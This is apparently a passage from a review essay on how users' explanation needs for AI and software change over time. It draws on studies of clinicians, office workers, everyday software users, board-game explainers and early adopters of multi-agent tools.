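This case is better evidence against asking abstract questions than against eliciting mental models early. The behaviour that inspired the graph, clinicians replaying videos for each other, had nothing to do with AI, and someone could have observed it before anyone trained a model. The specialists in Oliveira and colleagues' study, who diagnosed real images while thinking aloud, had plenty to say before there was a classifier behind the interface. Still, the clinician in Norway asked to see what the model had seen only after its prediction conflicted with her own assessment.

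We also don't know whether the graph improved clinicians' decisions. The developers were allowed to show a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. For the eighth infant, the system predicted a 76% risk, although the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. The specialist's first thought was "what did I miss?", and after another assessment the clinicians decided to monitor the child more closely. Without knowing how the child developed, we can't tell whether this was sensible caution or too much deference to the system. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians may read their own reasoning into the graph and feel they understand a model that is as opaque as before.

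### Which beliefs change with use

*How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007), a much older field study, followed people's beliefs about a system, starting before it was installed and continuing into daily use. The system used signals such as typing, mouse movements and the sound of talking to estimate whether managers in a university's human resources department could be interrupted. A screen outside each manager's door showed the estimate on a scale from red to green.

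The study lasted six weeks and had eight main participants, all office workers who reported to these managers and knew nothing about programming or machine learning. The researchers interviewed them once before the screens went up and four times afterwards, asking what the system could sense and how it turned this into a colour.

Participants' beliefs about the system's inputs changed a good deal over the weeks, and their lists got shorter. Early lists often included the manager's calendar, although the system didn't read the calendar's entries. Participants named about as many correct inputs in the last week as in the first (2.0 and 2.1 on average), but fewer wrong ones. Experience could also mislead them. One participant ruled out sound because the screen hadn't changed after she had a conversation in her manager's office, but the system did use sound to detect talking.

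The participants' beliefs about how the system worked as a whole hardly changed. Two thought it followed a simple set of rules, and three thought it compared current activity with what was usual for that manager, which was closest to the truth. One believed to the end that the manager set the colour by hand, and assumed when it was wrong that the manager had forgotten to change it. Half of the participants had screens that also listed the inputs behind each estimate, but the lists made no measurable difference to anyone's understanding. The person who thought the manager set the colour was in this half, and took the lists for the manager's justification of it.

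Participants in the study by Tullio and colleagues gave up some of their early expectations, but they could hold on to a wrong idea of the whole system through about five weeks of contrary evidence. Designers can't count on experience to correct such mistakes, which is a reason to look for them early. Beliefs about inputs are worth checking again later. However, the study had only eight participants, which is a modest basis for a general rule, and it tracked what people believed, not what they needed explained.

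### What people need explained in everyday software

The largest body of evidence on explanation needs comes from ordinary software, most of it not sold as AI. In *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) asked 84 people about the three programs they had used most recently, such as messengers, email and office software. To avoid leading respondents, they asked what had confused or frustrated them, then identified 315 explanation needs in the answers.

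*Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) used the same categories in a survey of 66 people, who reported 163 needs. The table compares both surveys with the results of Burgath and colleagues, whose participants read use case tables.

| What the need concerned | 84 people recalling recent use | 66 people recalling recent use | 13 people reading written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
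| Operating the software or finding one's way around it | 50% | 61% | 34% |
| The system's behaviour | 30% | 21% | 44% |
| Domain terms and elements specific to the system | 9% | 9% | 15% |
| Privacy and security | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| The user interface | 3% | 2% | 1% |

Only 15 of the 315 needs in the larger survey, about 5%, concerned an algorithm or its output, the usual subject of XAI. This is probably an underestimate, because an algorithm may have caused some of the surprises (16%), which are also in the "system behaviour" row. The row also includes bugs and crashes (8%) and the consequences of an action (2%), and counting all of it would raise the share to 30%. Domain terminology made up 4% of needs.

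These shares don't apply directly to AI systems that make important decisions. Someone denied a loan by an algorithm probably has different questions from someone who can't find a downloaded podcast. But people still have to operate software that contains AI. The data scientist at the factory might need to know how to tell the new software that the belt now runs faster, and none of the boxes in the Siemens diagrams covers operating the system.

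The table also allows a rough comparison between the needs people have when using software and those they have when reading about it. People who recalled using software mostly wanted to know how to do something, while people who read about it more often asked why the system behaves as it does. We would expect this if the two kinds of need differ, since people who have only read about software have not had to find their way around it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the people, the software and the questions also differed. Even within the larger survey, questions about operating the software made up 75% of the needs for productivity and creative programs but only 39.5% for entertainment and education.

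Deters and colleagues think that asking people what explanations they need is unreliable. Offering a specific explanation invites the "why-not mentality", and an open question leaves people guessing what they might want, which the researchers call "hypothetical bias". They therefore asked participants what they had been doing when a need arose. Of the 99 needs about operating software, 32 arose while people were clicking back and forth between screens and 24 when they gave up on an action.

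A program could record such behaviour, first in a prototype and later in the released product, without anyone having to question users. But it would miss some kinds of need. Only one of the 11 needs about privacy and security came with a recognisable pattern of behaviour, perhaps because someone who wonders where their data goes can carry on working. The patterns are also based on people's memories, and nobody has tested how well they predict a need.

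Participants in both surveys said updates confused them. One person in the larger survey got lost after an update moved some functions. No interview held before design could have uncovered that need for explanation, because a later update created it.

App reviews are one way to find out about such needs after release. In *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) drew on 4,495 app reviews, almost half of which (2,186) contained an explanation need. Reviews keep arriving and cost a company almost nothing, but they are a poor guide to how common each need is because, as Droste and colleagues point out, people tend to write one only when they are very frustrated. They also describe earlier work on 1,730 reviews of eight apps, in which Unterbusch and colleagues separated needs that an explanation would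 settle from problems it could only make less annoying. For example, a user whose app keeps crashing may appreciate knowing why, but mainly wants the crashes fixed.

Turning reviews into requirements also takes some judgment. Obaidi and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5, now long outdated, write requirements from 58 of the 139 reviews in that set that were about the Spotify app. Requirements engineers generally preferred requirements written by people, mainly because they were more relevant and correct.

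Groen, Deters and colleagues argue in *Requirements for cross-cutting qualities* that explanation needs depend more on the person than on the system, which would make them more stable than the evidence above suggests. In their examples, a sceptical user wants to know in detail how a system reached its answer, while a carefree one should hear about its limitations. They call these examples clichés and don't offer measurements. If they are right, a team can learn a lot about its users before there is any software. But they also write that flawed mental models lead to conflicts between what people expect and what they see a system do, and that explanations can help when this happens. A team can ask early how much detail people like, but it can't observe such a conflict until people have something to use.

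### When one answer leads to the next question

Needs can change within minutes, even when the thing being explained stays the same. Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues (2024), in *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations*, studied nine people who each explained the board game Quarto to someone without the game in front of them. The researchers interviewed each explainer before they met their listener. After the explanation, they played back a video of it, pausing to ask the explainer what the listener had known and needed at that moment.

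They sorted the answers into two kinds. "Architecture" covers the pieces, the rules and the goal, and "relevance" covers matters such as strategy and what the game is for. These are the passages about listeners' interests:

| Stage | Architecture | Relevance | Share on relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before meeting the listener | 58 | 107 | 65% |
| Start of the explanation | 25 | 2 | 7% |
| Middle | 66 | 23 | 26% |
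| End | 27 | 2 | 7% |

Before meeting their listeners, explainers mostly expected them to care about strategy, winning and enjoying themselves. Once the explanation began, they thought listeners mainly wanted to know about pieces and rules. They then had trouble predicting when interest in strategy would return, and usually found out because the listener asked. In the middle stage, 68 of the 89 passages were about interests that listeners had expressed themselves.

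Some of this shift comes from the questions, since the first interview was about what the listener might enjoy or find important in board games generally, while the later questions were about "knowledge needs" at a particular moment. The study recorded only what explainers believed about their listeners, so we don't know how often they were right.

But there is good reason to expect such shifts. In Quarto, players choose the piece their opponent has to place. One listener asked why they should hand over a piece that would let the other player win, a question that occurs only to someone who has just learned this rule. A design team listing users' needs is like the explainers before they met anyone. It may predict a user's first question, but the next one depends on the answer. For example, a data scientist who learns that the lamps were dim may then want to know how many good boards the classifier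 has rejected since six o'clock.

Software that answers follow-up questions would reduce the need to predict them all. This might not be enough, because some explainers stopped even though they could see gaps in their listener's knowledge, and several thought the listener would have to play the game to fill those gaps. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that explainable systems should track what a user knows and wants to know during the explanation.

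### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, choosing each one itself. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025) summarises a study by Brachman and colleagues in which 24 people at a large technology company used an agentic chatbot to look for information. Seventeen of them described it in terms of search, and only nine mentioned concepts such as large language models. Many judged an answer by simple signs such as its length, and they were often very confident in wrong answers.

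Participants wanted to know how the chatbot found its sources and which ones it prioritized. Sixteen wanted more detail about the system's logic, but only 11 of them opened the details it provided. The other five may have overlooked them or found them inconvenient. Even so, a team that had only asked people what they wanted would have overestimated how many would open the details.

Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who built and used tools in which several AI agents work together. The employees often compared the agents to a team of specialists, and one described a plumber, an electrician and a carpenter on a building site. Another compared agents to small software functions with predictable outputs.

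Participants described problems that these comparisons hadn't prepared them for, such as one agent's mistake feeding into the next agent's work, or agents getting stuck in loops that achieved nothing. The more agents there were, the harder it was to predict what they would do. Some participants wanted tools for tracing an error back to its source, though as developers they may have needed this more than ordinary users would. Naik and colleagues interviewed each person only once, so they couldn't observe how anyone's understanding changed.

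An early model of explanation needs is likely to become outdated with such systems, partly because what needs explaining may not exist until the agent has acted. Suppose an agent at the factory detects the Monday drop, finds some dark photographs, retrains the classifier on them and deploys the new version before anyone arrives. The data scientist would need to know which of these steps went wrong and whether she can undo it. The Siemens maintenance diagram ranks causes and actions for someone who still chooses what to do.

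The other reason is that the agent may change after release. The system outside the managers' offices could have kept learning, but Tullio and colleagues switched this off so that they wouldn't have to compare people's beliefs with a "moving target". Their findings about which beliefs last therefore apply to a system that didn't change. A correct belief about an agent can suddenly become false when the agent gets a new underlying model or access to new tools. Sanchez and colleagues treat how to capture mental models that keep evolving as an open question.

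Some early findings should still hold despite such changes. When a chatbot's developers replace its underlying model, people will probably still want to know which sources it relied on. But they may need to know different things about those sources, for instance if the new version can also read their private files.

### One early round or several

The hospital project gives the strongest support for eliciting needs more than once, because the clinicians' questions became specific only when they had predictions to react to. The surveys also found that updates create new needs. But none of these studies compared a team that elicited needs repeatedly with one that put the same effort into a single early round, so we don't know how much the extra rounds improve the explanations, or how many are worth doing.

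None of the studies followed the same people from before the design of an AI system into its use. Tullio and colleagues came close by interviewing the same eight people before and after the screens went up, but they had already built the system by the first interviews. Sporsem and colleagues followed the same clinicians from before the explanations existed until they were using them. That counts as "before design" if only the explanation interface matters, but the clinicians' first answers were too vague to compare with what they later asked for.

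The evidence therefore favours more than one round of elicitation, with different questions in each. Before design, a team can watch how people do the job now and look for mistaken ideas about the planned system that experience is unlikely to correct. After people have used a prototype on real cases, the team can ask what surprised them, and ask again when an update changes what the system does.
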